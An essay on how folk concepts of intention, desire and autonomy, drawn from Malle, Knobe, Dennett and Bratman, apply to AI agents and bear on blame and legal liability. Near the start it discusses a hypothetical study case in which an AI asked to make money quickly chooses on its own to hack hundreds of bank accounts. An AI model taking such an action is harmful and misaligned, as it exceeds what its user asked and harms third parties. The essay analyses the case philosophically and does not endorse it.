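# Intention, Desire and Autonomy: How Ordinary Concepts of Agency Apply to Artificial Agents

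## Folk concepts, mental states and responsibility

People explain what others do by saying what they wanted, what they meant to do and whether they acted freely. Philosophers have analysed these ideas for centuries, and psychologists have measured how people use them. People now use the same words to talk about robots, chatbots and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision). It is unclear how well the words apply to these systems, or how using them anyway should affect blame and the law.

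*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment built around a story that shows the difficulty. A user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly." He doesn't mention banks or crime. The system weighs several ways of making money, chooses hacking, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at one bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

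Brown wanted money and the system took up that aim, but breaking into the accounts seems to have been only a means to it, not something the system wanted for its own sake. The hack appears intentional, because the system compared options and picked this one, and nothing happened by accident. Nobody ordered the hack, so in that respect the system had autonomy, meaning freedom from another's control, although its developers had built whatever made hacking look best. Carro and Lagnado write that the AI "took the initiative" and "decided" to hack, which somewhat encourages readers to see the act as intentional and autonomous.

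### Wanting, intending and acting intentionally

Desire and intention are folk concepts, which ordinary people share and use without theory, and which researchers study through people's judgments and language. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea*, compare a folk concept to a filter. It sorts what people perceive into categories, which then shape what they predict and whom they blame. For example, a passenger jostled on a train almost immediately classes the contact as a shove or a stumble, and that judgment determines whether they get angry.

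There is decent evidence that people share the concept of doing something intentionally. In an earlier experiment that Malle and Nelson describe, participants rated twenty behaviours from "not at all" to "completely" intentional. About half first read a definition of the word. Agreement was high whether or not participants had read the definition. On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group.

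A pro attitude is any mental state that favours something, such as hoping that a friend recovers, wanting a coffee or planning to resign. A desire is a pro attitude that can be about anything and that a person need not act on. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) give the examples of someone who wants world peace but plans no steps towards it, and someone who wants to scream at her boss but has decided not to. An intention is a pro attitude towards one's own action that a person reaches by reasoning and commits to. In another of Malle and Knobe's examples, a diner hesitates between a hamburger and a slice of pizza, chooses the hamburger after some thought, and does not deliberate again when the waiter comes. People distinguish desires from intentions by what the state is about, its role in reasoning and the person's commitment to it.

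An intentional action is one done on purpose, not by accident or reflex. Someone who sweeps a vase off a shelf to spite its owner breaks it intentionally, but someone who catches it with an elbow does not. An intention is a state of a person and may never lead to action, while acting intentionally is a way of doing something. Ordinary speakers respect the difference. In one study in Malle and Nelson's article, a darts novice hits the triple 20, a very hard throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Most participants (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55% said that the first hit was intentional. A second experiment, about a man tossing a coin to decide whether his friends would see a film, separated desire, knowledge and skill. When he wanted tails and knew what tails stood for, 81% said that he tried to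 get tails, but only 3% said that he made the coin land on tails intentionally. That figure rose to 76% when the story also gave him the skill to control the coin.

Malle and Knobe used such results to build a five-component model. To act intentionally, a person needs a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action leads to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to do so and awareness of what they are doing. For the bank hack, nobody would dispute the skill component, while awareness would probably be disputed most.

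People also blame an intention separately from the act. Malle and Nelson had 72 students read about a woman who decides to call a disliked colleague at six in the morning because she knows he hates calls at home. In one version she does it. In the other she dials her mother first, and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. On a scale from 0 to 7, blame for the call fell from 5.7 to 1.5 when it was accidental. Blame for having intended to call hardly changed (5.3 against 4.9).

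People also sometimes judge that an agent acted intentionally without attributing a matching intention, which is a problem for the five-component model. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra review an experiment in which a company chairman approves a programme to raise profits after hearing that it will also harm the environment, which he says he does not care about. Asked whether he harmed the environment intentionally, 87% of participants said yes, but only 29% said that it was his intention to harm it. If acting intentionally required a matching intention, the first figure should not exceed the second. When "help" replaced "harm", the figures fell to 20% and 0%. The gap widened to 80% against 12% in a follow-up where everyone answered both questions, so it does not come from putting the two questions to different people.

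Malle and Nelson argue that dislike of the chairman affects how people use "intentionally". Knobe and Burra reply that this leaves the main thing unexplained, since the same dislike should also affect how people use "intention" and apparently does not. Their objection seems right, but it does not show which use of "intentionally" is correct. Judgements about machines therefore depend heavily on how a question is worded. Brown's AI chose hacking as its means, but the clients' losses look more like the chairman's pollution, a foreseeable by-product of making money. A survey might well find that people say the AI harmed the clients "intentionally" but had no "intention" to harm them.

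### Three stances towards one machine

People can use these words about a machine without claiming anything about its inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) made this point in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess-playing computer, whose next move an opponent might try to predict in three ways.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a chess computer's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical energy from the typed move to the printed reply. This would succeed in principle but is hopeless in practice, except for simple predictions such as that an unplugged computer will do nothing. Someone taking the design stance relies on knowing how the machine is built to function, and follows the program's instructions to work out the reply, assuming that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already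 too complex for this, even for their designers. The remaining option is the intentional stance, which means predicting or explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational and crediting it with beliefs and desires. One treats the computer rather like a human opponent, assuming that it has the goal of checkmate and information about the board, and expects it to make the most rational move for a player in that position. This prediction can fail even when every part works, because a badly designed program will not play the rational move.

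Which stance a person takes depends on the job. Dennett's chess player takes the intentional stance, the engineer improving the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. One person can switch between them without contradiction, so taking the intentional stance does not by itself commit anyone to the view that the machine has a mind. Dennett's definition requires only that crediting the system with beliefs and desires helps to explain and predict its behavior. The calculation and the prediction are the same whether one calls the credited states beliefs or merely an "information-store". Dennett added that people treat chess computers this way regardless of whether the machines are conscious or belong to the community of moral agents. Similarly, a bank's security staff can assume that Brown's AI is after money and ask where it will strike next without having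 a view on whether it really wants anything.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) use a cartoon to make a similar point in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. Viewers who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks away from his pancakes understand that he is angry and wants the pancakes back, but do not believe that he exists. The comparison is limited because people have a practical stake in predicting real machines, such as keeping a bank account safe, that they do not have with a cartoon character. That stake may push them from treating a system as if it had aims towards thinking that it has them. Researchers who work on language models face the same temptation. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that intentional vocabulary is already everywhere in experiments on these models and that Dennett's stance supplies the missing justification.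 The stance justifies the vocabulary as a tool of explanation, but a claim that the models have minds would need a further argument.

The word "intentional" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Philosophers use "intentionality" for what Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, call "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything. Desires and fears are intentional in this sense, just as plans are. The intentional stance takes its name from this technical sense, while "intentional action" has the everyday sense of something done on purpose.

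### Causing harm, deserving blame and being liable

The question "Who was responsible for the bank's losses?" can be about what caused them, who is to blame or who can be sued. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, and it requires no mind. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, give the example of a traffic jam. A late employee can attribute the lateness to the jam, but it would be odd to hold the jam blameworthy. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame, and a machine seems a poor candidate on the main philosophical accounts of blame that Stuart and Kneer survey. Some philosophers hold that blaming someone means judging that they showed ill will. Others hold that blame consists in resentment or indignation. Miranda Fricker argues that its chief purpose is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry, but it is hard to see how a bank-hacking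 program could be made to feel sorry.

Legal liability is a consequence imposed by law, such as a duty to pay damages or a criminal sentence. It can differ from moral blame, as when an employer who did nothing wrong has to pay for damage caused by a careless driver on its staff. Liability for an injury ordinarily requires that the defendant was a "but-for" cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In Brown's case that test excludes very little. The money would presumably still be there if Brown had not made his request, if the system had chosen a different method, if the developer had not released the system, or if the bank's security had not had holes. Someone has to select among these causes, which Carro and Lagnado call the problem of cause selection.

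Criminal guilt usually also requires mens rea, a mental state such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. One way to supply it for a machine is to look to the people behind it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an AI agent as "a proxy for the intent of its author or designer", while leaving the end user with final responsibility for using the service. This proposal works best when the agent does roughly what its designer had in mind. If no designer intended theft, the agent has no such intent to stand in for, and Brown did not intend theft either. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody seems to be a proper target of blame, because the people involved lacked the intent, knowledge or control, and the machine is not the sort of thing one can blame. Some deny that such gaps exist. Alex Leveringhaus, whom Stuart and Kneer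 cite, argues that users who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what the AI then causes. This argument would apply to Brown only if he knew he was taking a risk.

### What people attribute and what would be correct

The whole subject involves a descriptive question about what people attribute to machines and a normative question about which attributions would be correct. The answer to the second depends on which of the attributed properties machines have and, for blame, on what makes someone an appropriate target.

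Mental state attribution is saying or judging that something has a belief, a desire, an intention or another mental state. It always involves inference because, as Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, nobody observes another's mental states directly. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants gave large language models an average rating of 59 for traits such as knowing and deciding, and 12 for traits such as happiness and hope. These ratings describe the participants' judgments, and they would be valid as such whether or not language models decide anything.

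People can widely agree that a machine has intentions and still be wrong. People who share a concept share a rule for putting evidence together, as Malle and Nelson say of intentionality, but they can all apply that rule to the same misleading evidence. Fluent speech is good evidence of a mind in a human being and may be much poorer evidence in a system trained on human text. The chairman experiment also raises the worry that moral disapproval may shape people's answers. The descriptive work still bears on the normative question. If "intention" is a folk concept, studying how people use it shows what a machine would need in order to have one in the ordinary sense. Whether a given machine meets those conditions is then a question of fact that a poll cannot settle. Malle and Knobe explicitly set aside what desires and intentions ultimately are, and Carro and Lagnado likewise call their approach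 descriptive.

Mistaken attributions still have consequences. Stuart and Kneer worry that people who blame an AI system may excuse its owners, users or designers, which is a greater concern if the blame is misplaced. Judges and jurors also bring their ordinary concepts to legal decisions. Carro and Lagnado note that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. Malle and Nelson argue that jurors will confuse the legal definition of intent with their own when the two differ slightly. They cite the English case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through the letter box of a house and set it on fire, killing two children. She said that she had meant only to frighten their mother. English law at the time could count a result as intended if it was a natural and probable consequence of the act. Sixteen of the twenty groups of students who discussed a version of the case concluded that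 she had not killed the children intentionally.

The legal scholar Nicola Lacey doubts that "intention" has a settled ordinary meaning, since juries keep asking judges what the word means. Malle and Nelson reply that the confusion arises in court, where the law has already distorted that meaning. Their evidence that people agree on the meaning outside court is fairly strong, but much of it comes from American undergraduates, and they concede that other cultures may count different acts as intentional.

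Designers have a more immediate reason to care how people attribute mental states to robots. Thellman and colleagues argue that people who deal with complex robots will often have to rely entirely on interpreting them as having beliefs and goals. A pedestrian about to step in front of a driverless car, for example, cannot consult its program, so she has to judge whether it has seen her and intends to stop. The car's designers need to know what will lead her to think so.

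## How people tell an intention from a desire

Much of the evidence on these concepts comes from two works by Malle and Knobe, one from 1997 on what makes an action intentional and one from 2001 on how people decide whether someone intends to do something or only wants to.

### What people mean by "intentionally"

For their 1997 study, Malle and Knobe asked 159 undergraduates what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. Malle and Nelson report that twenty students offered only synonyms such as "on purpose". Of the other definitions, 51% mentioned an intention or decision to act, 39% beliefs about the action or its effects, 27% a desire for some outcome and 23% awareness of what one is doing. Nobody named all four components, although the question did not really ask for a complete definition. Students who named more than one distinguished between them. One wrote that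 the person "meant to act that way and was motivated to do so", which separates an intention from a desire.

The students did not mention skill. Its role became clear only when Malle and Knobe asked people to judge cases, such as the lucky darts throw. Malle and Nelson suspect that the students were thinking of social behaviour, where people can usually take skill for granted. People's definitions are an incomplete guide to how they use a concept, and their judgments about cases are probably better evidence.

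In the coin-toss experiment, most participants said that the man tried to get tails when he wanted it and knew what it stood for, but only 21% did when he had the desire without the belief, and 31% when he had the belief without the desire. Desire and belief together therefore lead to an intention, while skill and awareness affect only whether the person acts intentionally. According to *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997), earlier theories in psychology and philosophy each left out at least one of the five components.

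People also explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. Malle had one group rate how intentional twenty behaviours were and another group explain why they happened. The second group mostly explained intentional behaviours by the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the agent acted on, and unintentional ones by causes that involved no decision. The first group's ratings closely predicted which type of explanation the second group gave (r = 0.93).

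*Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original rating study with samples of 46 and 817 and again found high agreement in people's ratings, with or without a definition. But people using a rating scale can agree that a case is unclear. When people had to answer yes or no for the original twenty behaviours, they agreed strongly on only thirteen. Between 27% and 63% called each of the other seven intentional.

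### Content

The five-component model includes both desire and intention but does not explain how an observer tells which one a person has. Malle and Knobe begin their 2001 chapter with the example of Lisa, who suspects that Brian would like to ask her to marry him. He has discussed it with friends and written about it in his diary, and his face lights up when anyone mentions marriage. Lisa cannot tell whether he has decided to propose or only wishes to. Malle and Knobe argue that people distinguish intentions from desires by looking at the attitude's content, its role in reasoning and the person's degree of commitment.

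The content, or directedness, of a pro attitude is what the attitude is about. An intention has to be about its holder's own action, so a person can want a lot of money but cannot intend it. She can want an athlete to win and intend to help by paying for a first-rate coach, but she cannot intend the athlete's victory. Aristotle made much the same observation about choice.

To look for this difference, Malle and Knobe collected between 30 and 100 uses of each of six verbs from American newspapers and magazines, and coded whether each attitude was about the agent. The attitude was about the agent in 98% of cases for the intention verbs ("intend", "plan" and "decide") and 63% for the desire verbs ("want", "wish" and "hope"). An attitude about someone else's action is therefore almost certainly a desire, but one about the agent could easily be an intention or a desire.

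Coders also rated how much control the agent had over what each sentence described, on a scale from −2 to +2, without seeing which verb the journalist had used. Average ratings for desire verbs ran from −0.28 for "wish" to 0.24 for "want", and those for intention verbs ran from 0.94 for "plan" to 1.46 for "decide". The gap was smaller when Malle and Knobe compared only sentences about the agent's own actions (0.62 for desire and 1.24 for intention). People often want to do things they may not manage, but they mostly intend things within their power.

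In a separate test, 109 students filled in a blank with one of five verbs. For "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!", 94% chose a desire verb, nearly always "want". For "I am serious: I ___ to be back by midnight!", 82% chose an intention verb. Both sentences are equally emphatic, so the difference suggests that people do not think of an intention as just a very strong desire.

Grammar may explain much of this result. "I hope you to be back" and "I decide you to be back" are ungrammatical, so most of the verbs on the list did not fit the first sentence, whatever students thought about intentions. Only 2% chose "hope", even though it is a desire verb. Malle and Knobe treat the grammar as a product of the concept. That is plausible, but if so, the fill-in test adds little to the count of news sentences. The controllability ratings are stronger evidence, because the gap remains among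 sentences about the agent's own actions.

There are apparent exceptions, such as "I intend you to marry my cousin's son." Malle and Knobe read this as shorthand for intending to bring the marriage about. They take "I intend to be the next president" to mean that the speaker really wants the office and will try everything to get it. Reinterpreting counterexamples this freely makes their theory somewhat hard to refute, although such sentences were very rare in the news sample.

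Malle and Knobe also speculate about why desires and intentions differ in content. In the ordinary picture of the mind, an intention is the last state before an action, so it has to specify which action to perform. A desire for world peace comes earlier and leads to action only together with other states, such as a belief about what would promote peace, so it need not specify an action.

### Role in reasoning

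Many desires are also about one's own actions, such as wanting to slap an annoying co-worker, so content alone often does not distinguish a desire from an intention. Malle and Knobe's second criterion is that desires typically feed into reasoning while intentions result from it. People do not usually reason their way to wanting chocolate, but wanting it may start them thinking about how to get some, and that thinking may produce an intention to go to the corner shop.

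To test this, Malle and Knobe asked 206 students to choose the missing verb in the same phrase at different points in a character's train of thought. In one story, Carl would like to show his relatives that he is generous, "so he ___ to make a large charity donation", and 97% chose an intention verb. In another version, Carl ___ to make the donation but does not know much about charities, which suggests that he is still deliberating, and 43% chose an intention verb. The results were similar for a story about Beth, who is in dire financial trouble. When buying high-risk stock followed from her need for money, 89% chose an intention verb, compared with 30% when she was still afraid of losing a lot of money.

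Most of the shift in these totals came from "decide", which rose from 16% to 49% in Carl's story and from 6% to 64% in Beth's. "Intend" hardly changed, rising from 13% to 15% for Carl and falling from 13% to 9% for Beth. "Decide" describes the act of concluding a deliberation, which makes it a natural fit for a clause that begins with "so". The stories show that people use "decide" for the end of reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that people regard intention, the state that follows, as a product of reasoning.

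The news sample provides some independent support, though few sentences contained a cue such as "because" or "therefore". Among verbs with such a cue, 38 of the 42 intention verbs described the result of reasoning, and 9 of the 15 desire verbs described an input to it. The evidence is fairly good for intentions but weak for desires, since 9 out of 15 is barely better than chance, and Malle and Knobe call the desire trend the weaker one.

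Philosophers have also pointed out that the roles can switch. A woman who already intends to fly to London may reason from that intention to a choice of airport, and deliberation can leave someone with a new desire. Malle and Knobe accept this and claim only that onlookers use an attitude's role in reasoning as a clue to whether it is an intention or a desire.

According to Malle and Knobe, people expect some reasoning to come between wanting to do something and intending to do it because the person has two things to check. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on Saturday has to ask whether she is capable of it and whether she would rather do something else that day. If she decides that she can't do it, or that she would rather do something else, she can still want to climb without intending to.

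### Commitment

The third criterion is commitment, because reasoning can also end without a decision. Malle and Knobe take their sense of the term from philosophers such as Michael Bratman. A person is committed in this sense when they have settled on a course of action and treat the question as closed, whether or not they have promised anything.

Observers cannot see commitment directly, so they infer it from at least three signs. The first is early investment, such as buying a concert ticket in advance. The second is giving up alternatives, especially ones that are actually available. The third is exposure to sanctions, as when someone announces a plan publicly and would lose credibility by dropping it. Malle and Knobe illustrate all three with someone who intends to stay with a romantic partner. The couple buy things together, stop dating other people, and introduce each other to friends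 and family.

Students' verb choices closely followed such signs. When a speaker said that Sheila ___ to go to a particular Thai restaurant and that "you can find her there", 96% chose an intention verb. Only 7% did so when the speaker said that Sarah ___ to go to a Thai restaurant "perhaps", or to almost any Asian one. The absence of a sign also affected their choices. In another example, a speaker said of a man who likes the band U2, "I doubt he ___ to go to the concert", because he had no ticket yet. Here 83% chose an intention verb, presumably because lacking a ticket is a reason to doubt that he intends to go, but hardly a reason to doubt that he would like to.

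Malle and Knobe's best evidence that commitment comes in degrees is a set of three sentences about a woman who may move to Europe, each with a missing verb. When she had "already given notice", 84% of participants chose an intention verb for the blank. This fell to 41% when the only detail was that the move would be "next year", and to 15% when the timing was "some day" and the reason was a childhood dream.

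The sentences differ in more than commitment. The move becomes more distant, and "childhood dream" strongly suggests a desire, so it is unsurprising that 55% chose "hope" in the last version. But the pattern holds across several verbs, whereas the charity and stock results each depend on one. "Intend" fell from 29% to 14% to 8%, and "plan" and "decide" also fell. Of the three criteria, commitment seems to be the one the verb-choice tests support best.

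### Three steps and what they are for

Malle and Knobe combine the criteria into a procedure. An onlooker first asks whether the attitude is about the person's own action. If it is, the onlooker asks whether it came out of reasoning, and then whether the person is committed. The attitude counts as an intention only if it passes all three tests; otherwise it is a desire.

In Lisa's case, proposing would be Brian's own action, so he passes the first test. His diary and his talks with friends suggest that he is reasoning about it, but not that he has reached a conclusion. She has seen no sign of commitment. If she learned that he had bought a ring and told his parents, she could probably skip the first two tests, since people rarely commit to an action without thinking about it first. Malle and Knobe allow for this shortcut when someone already expects to find an intention.

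Malle and Knobe are reluctant to add further conditions that philosophers have proposed. One is that the person must be able to control the action. They reply that what matters is whether she believes she can. A driver who does not know that her car won't start can intend to start it, but once she knows, she can only wish to. Another proposed condition is that the person must have a plan, yet people will say that a presidential candidate intends to reform the prisons before he has worked out how. A third is that someone who intends to act must believe that she will. Malle and Knobe had no data on this, but they note that it would be odd for someone to say that she intends to go to a party but is certain she won't.

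People need both concepts because each is useful for different things. Knowing what someone intends is the best way to predict what they will do next, but an onlooker seldom knows this. Knowing what someone wants allows less precise predictions in many more situations. For example, knowing that Anne wants to make a lot of money reveals little about what she will do at a party this evening, but it is useful in many other dealings with her. Desires are also usually better for explaining why someone did something. "Because she intended to" is a poor explanation, whereas "because she wanted the money" connects the act with other things she does.

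The distinction also affects what people can criticise. A woman can want both to attend a talk at three o'clock and to go running at three without making a mistake. If she intends to do both, knowing that they clash, she has made a mistake, because her reasoning should have turned her conflicting desires into a consistent set of intentions. For the same reason, people can argue with an intention. If someone announces that she is going to date her secretary, people will probably point out the disadvantages. If she says only that she sometimes feels an urge to, she can accept every objection and still feel the urge. These claims about prediction, criticism and argument are plausible, but Malle and Knobe offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

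### How far the evidence goes

None of these studies used artificial agents. Carl, Beth and the woman moving to Europe are all human, so the students could take for granted that they had desires and intentions of some kind and only had to decide which. With a robot, an onlooker may first have to decide whether it has either. Signs of commitment may also be weaker evidence in a robot. Giving notice is good evidence of a person's intention because people know what losing a job means, but it isn't obvious what a program would have to give up to show the same thing. Researchers have since based studies of robots on this work, but the original data do not show that the findings apply to them.

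The samples are narrow even for human cases. The participants were American college students who answered the items in the middle of long questionnaires, and the news sentences were edited English prose. Speakers of a language with different verbs might distinguish intentions from desires differently.

Malle and Knobe's design also has a problem, which Hoffman (2003) points out in *A Reading of … The Distinction between Desire and Intention*. They gave people a cue and then asked for a label, which shows that people can infer the label from the cue, but not that they rely on the cue in everyday life. Hoffman's objection seems right, and it applies especially to the three-step procedure, because no item tested whether people take the steps in order. Nor did any item combine the cues systematically, for example by describing someone who is fully committed to an action without having reasoned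 about it at all.

Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) came close to that case in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, where they asked 197 American adults about simple acts that take little or no thought. In one story, a dog runs in front of a car and the driver slams on the brakes. Participants agreed that she "intended to do that", with an average rating of 5.94 on a scale from 1 to 7. We would expect a lower rating if people required reasoning before they spoke of an intention. Participants may have assumed that the driver reasoned very fast, but it seems more likely that reasoning is typical of intentions without being necessary. That fits Malle and Knobe's talk of clues better than it fits their three-step model.

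Some phrases do not follow these rules. People speak of "intended consequences", but a consequence is not an action. They say that someone bought a lottery ticket "with the intention of winning the jackpot", although nobody can decide to win. Malle and Knobe argue that these phrases refer to desires, even though they share a root with "intend". They suggest that people use "intended" partly to assign blame for what has happened, whereas they use "intend" to predict what someone will do. This is reasonable, but it limits the model to the verb "intend" and its near-synonyms, which makes it narrower than it first appears.

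The difference between intention and desire matters a good deal in law, because legal texts often refer to intending a result. Malle and Nelson object in particular to treating a foreseen result as an intended one. A dentist may know that a treatment will hurt, but most people would be uncomfortable saying that she intends the pain. Malle and Nelson would prefer to ask whether the person wanted the result and acted to bring it about, merely anticipated it, or did neither.

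### Intention and acting intentionally

The chairman experiment also concerns a result that someone foresaw without wanting. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, first tried the story on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read that the programme would harm the environment, 82% said the chairman harmed it intentionally. Of those who read that it would help, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. This pattern is known as the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

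Knobe then repeated the experiment with a military story, in case the result depended on how people see corporations. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the order sends them into the enemy's line of fire and some die, and 77% of participants said he put them there intentionally. In the other, the order takes them out of the line of fire, and 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people assigned a lot of blame for the bad side effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the good ones (1.4).

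In 1997 Knobe and Malle concluded that people call an outcome intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe later described that conclusion as "too hasty", having found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. This finding is very robust and has since reappeared in a sample of almost 8,000 people.

Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but deny that it was his intention to harm it. Knobe and Burra argue from this that "intention" and "intentionally" may express two unrelated concepts. "Intention" would then describe a state of mind, while "intentionally" would partly express a moral judgement. One could try to keep the concepts connected by holding that acting intentionally requires only some relevant intention, such as the chairman's intention to start the programme. Knobe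 and Burra reply that philosophers look for such repairs mainly because the two English words sound alike.

They support this with two arguments about language. First, "intentionally" does not work like similar adverbs. Doing something lovingly means doing it in the manner of someone who feels love, but a person can knock over a vase intentionally while doing everything possible to make it look like an accident. Second, many languages build their word for "intentionally" from a root that doesn't mean "intention". The Turkish *bilerek* comes from a word for knowledge, and the Hindi *jaan-bujhkar* comes from *jaan*, "to know".

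Knobe and Burra translated the chairman story into Hindi for 61 students. When the programme harmed the environment, 75% said the chairman did it *jaan-bujhkar*. When it helped, only 14% did, although 90% of those asked agreed that he knew it would help. The Hindi word therefore behaves much like "intentionally" and does not simply mean "knowingly". The study was small, and only about twenty people answered the question about knowledge. All the participants were connected with South Asian student groups at Princeton and Yale, so they presumably spoke English every day and may have used the Hindi word as they would use "intentionally".

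People use "intended" and "intentionally" similarly in ordinary cases. When Mele and colleagues described a man who turns on his computer, which then crashes, participants rated the two words almost identically for turning it on (6.45 and 6.61) and for making it crash (1.40 and 1.45). This makes it harder to believe that the concepts are unrelated. But the man did not expect the crash, whereas the chairman knew what would happen, so the result does not rule out that people apply the words differently in cases like the chairman's.

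The split may come partly from how researchers ask the question. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports that people rarely call a bad side effect intentional when they can choose among several descriptions. They distinguish between bringing it about "knowingly" and bringing it about "intentionally", even when the act is immoral. People who could answer only yes or no may have said yes because "no" seemed to excuse the chairman. If so, the original percentages exaggerate how much people's concept of acting intentionally depends on morality.

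Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, doubts that such results can reveal the concept at all, because people's answers reflect both their grasp of a concept and everything else that affects how they use it, such as emotion or a wish not to sound lenient. Separating the two would require an accepted theory of what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers don't have one. Some theories count every judgment a person makes with a concept as part of having it, and others count none. The same doubt applies to Malle and Knobe's verb choices, which are also evidence of how people use a concept. It matters less for predicting what people will say about a robot, which requires only a stable pattern of use.

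Machery also offers a different explanation of the pattern, one that does not involve morality. He suggests that people see the environmental harm as a cost that the chairman accepts for the sake of profit, and that they think of costs as things one incurs intentionally. This reasoning does not apply to a free benefit, which is not a cost. To test this, he told 126 students about Joe, who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version Joe learns that it now costs a dollar more, and in the other he learns that it comes in a commemorative cup. In both versions he says that he doesn't care. Of the students who read about the price, 95% said that Joe paid the extra dollar intentionally, but only 45% of the others said that he got the cup intentionally. Large majorities in both groups considered what he did neither praiseworthy nor blameworthy.

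This is good evidence that an asymmetry can arise without any moral judgment, but it is less clear that it explains people's judgments about the chairman. People may call Joe's payment intentional because it is his means of getting the drink he wants, whereas harming the environment did nothing to bring in the chairman's profits.

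## Whether an artificial agent can have intentions

The folk criteria for intention (content, role in reasoning and commitment) come from studies of how people judge other people, but they also suggest a test for machines. To meet the first, a program would need a state that specifies something the program itself will do, such as booking a particular flight. To meet the second, it would have to reach that state by comparing options. Ordinary software can meet both. For example, a chess program's choice of move concerns its own action and results from a search through the alternatives. Commitment is harder to meet. A simple chess program starts a new search after each reply from its opponent, whatever line it was following a move earlier, so nothing in it corresponds to having settled on a plan.

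### Why intentions are not just desires and beliefs

Much of the computer science on commitment starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues against the view that an intention is just a suitable combination of desires and beliefs. He points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. Suppose Marta wants to go to Lisbon on Friday, likes the morning and afternoon flights equally, and settles on the morning one. Neither flight has become more attractive to her, but she now plans around the morning flight, and her earlier desires and beliefs do not account for this change.

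A defender of the reduction could reply that Marta has gained the belief that she will take the morning flight. But she believes this because she has decided to take it, so the belief seems to depend on the intention and can hardly replace it. Bratman calls his case indirect. He describes what intentions do if they are distinct states, and the more plausible that description is, the weaker the case for the reduction.

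*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that guide further reasoning. Marta's intention does this in three ways. It resists reconsideration, so she does not compare the two flights again whenever she thinks about Friday. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people often leave a question closed out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reopen it. Her intention also prompts means-end reasoning, because the plan is incomplete and she still has to work out how to reach the airport by seven. Finally, it filters out options that conflict with her plans, so she does not weigh an invitation to lunch in Berlin on Friday against the trip.

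The filter depends on the requirement that a person's intentions, unlike her desires, be consistent. Bratman defends this requirement on practical grounds, arguing that plans help people coordinate their actions over time and with other people, and that a plan nobody could carry out is useless for that.

The same demand leads Bratman to deny that people intend everything they do intentionally. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so he can hit either target but not both. If he hits the first one through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if that required an intention to hit it, then by symmetry he would also intend to hit the second, and he would have two intentions he knows are incompatible. Trying for both is sensible, so he must be able to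 hit the target intentionally without intending to.

Software often pursues several options at once when it can achieve only one of them. For example, a travel program might request a seat from each of two airlines when its budget covers only one seat. If it obtains one of these seats on purpose, that is not yet evidence that it intended to obtain that particular seat.

### Commitment in logic and in software

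Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, developed a logic of intention that could also serve as a specification for artificial agents. Its central notion is the persistent goal. For an agent x and a condition φ, such as Marta's being in Lisbon, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give a definition that, in shorter notation, reads:

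Pₓφ ≡ GₓLφ ∧ Bₓ¬φ ∧ [(Bₓφ ∨ Bₓ□¬φ) before ¬GₓLφ]

Pₓφ means that the agent has φ as a persistent goal. Gₓ stands for what the agent has as a goal and Bₓ for what it believes. Lφ means that φ is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬φ means that φ will never be true. An agent therefore has φ as a persistent goal if it has the goal that φ come about later, believes that φ is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be. The first two conditions describe any goal that an agent has not yet reached. The third adds commitment, because the agent cannot give up the goal just because it finds something slightly better.

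An agent intends to perform an action if it has a persistent goal of believing that it is about to perform the action and then immediately performing it. The belief requirement excludes accidents, so a program that books a seat because of a bug does not carry out an intention to book it. The overview *Cohen and Levesque* (1994) lists seven conditions, following Bratman, that the definition should satisfy. Among other things, agents should be inclined to try again after a failure, and they need not intend all the side effects they expect.

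The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that the logic has some odd consequences. For instance, an agent cannot intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes it has not yet reached that goal, and an agent that has just swung an axe believes that it has just swung one. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an expected result. A lumberjack who swings twice intends a deeper cut the second time. They conclude that agents intend actions for what the actions will bring about, not for their own sake. If that is right, the content of an intention includes an outcome as well as an action.

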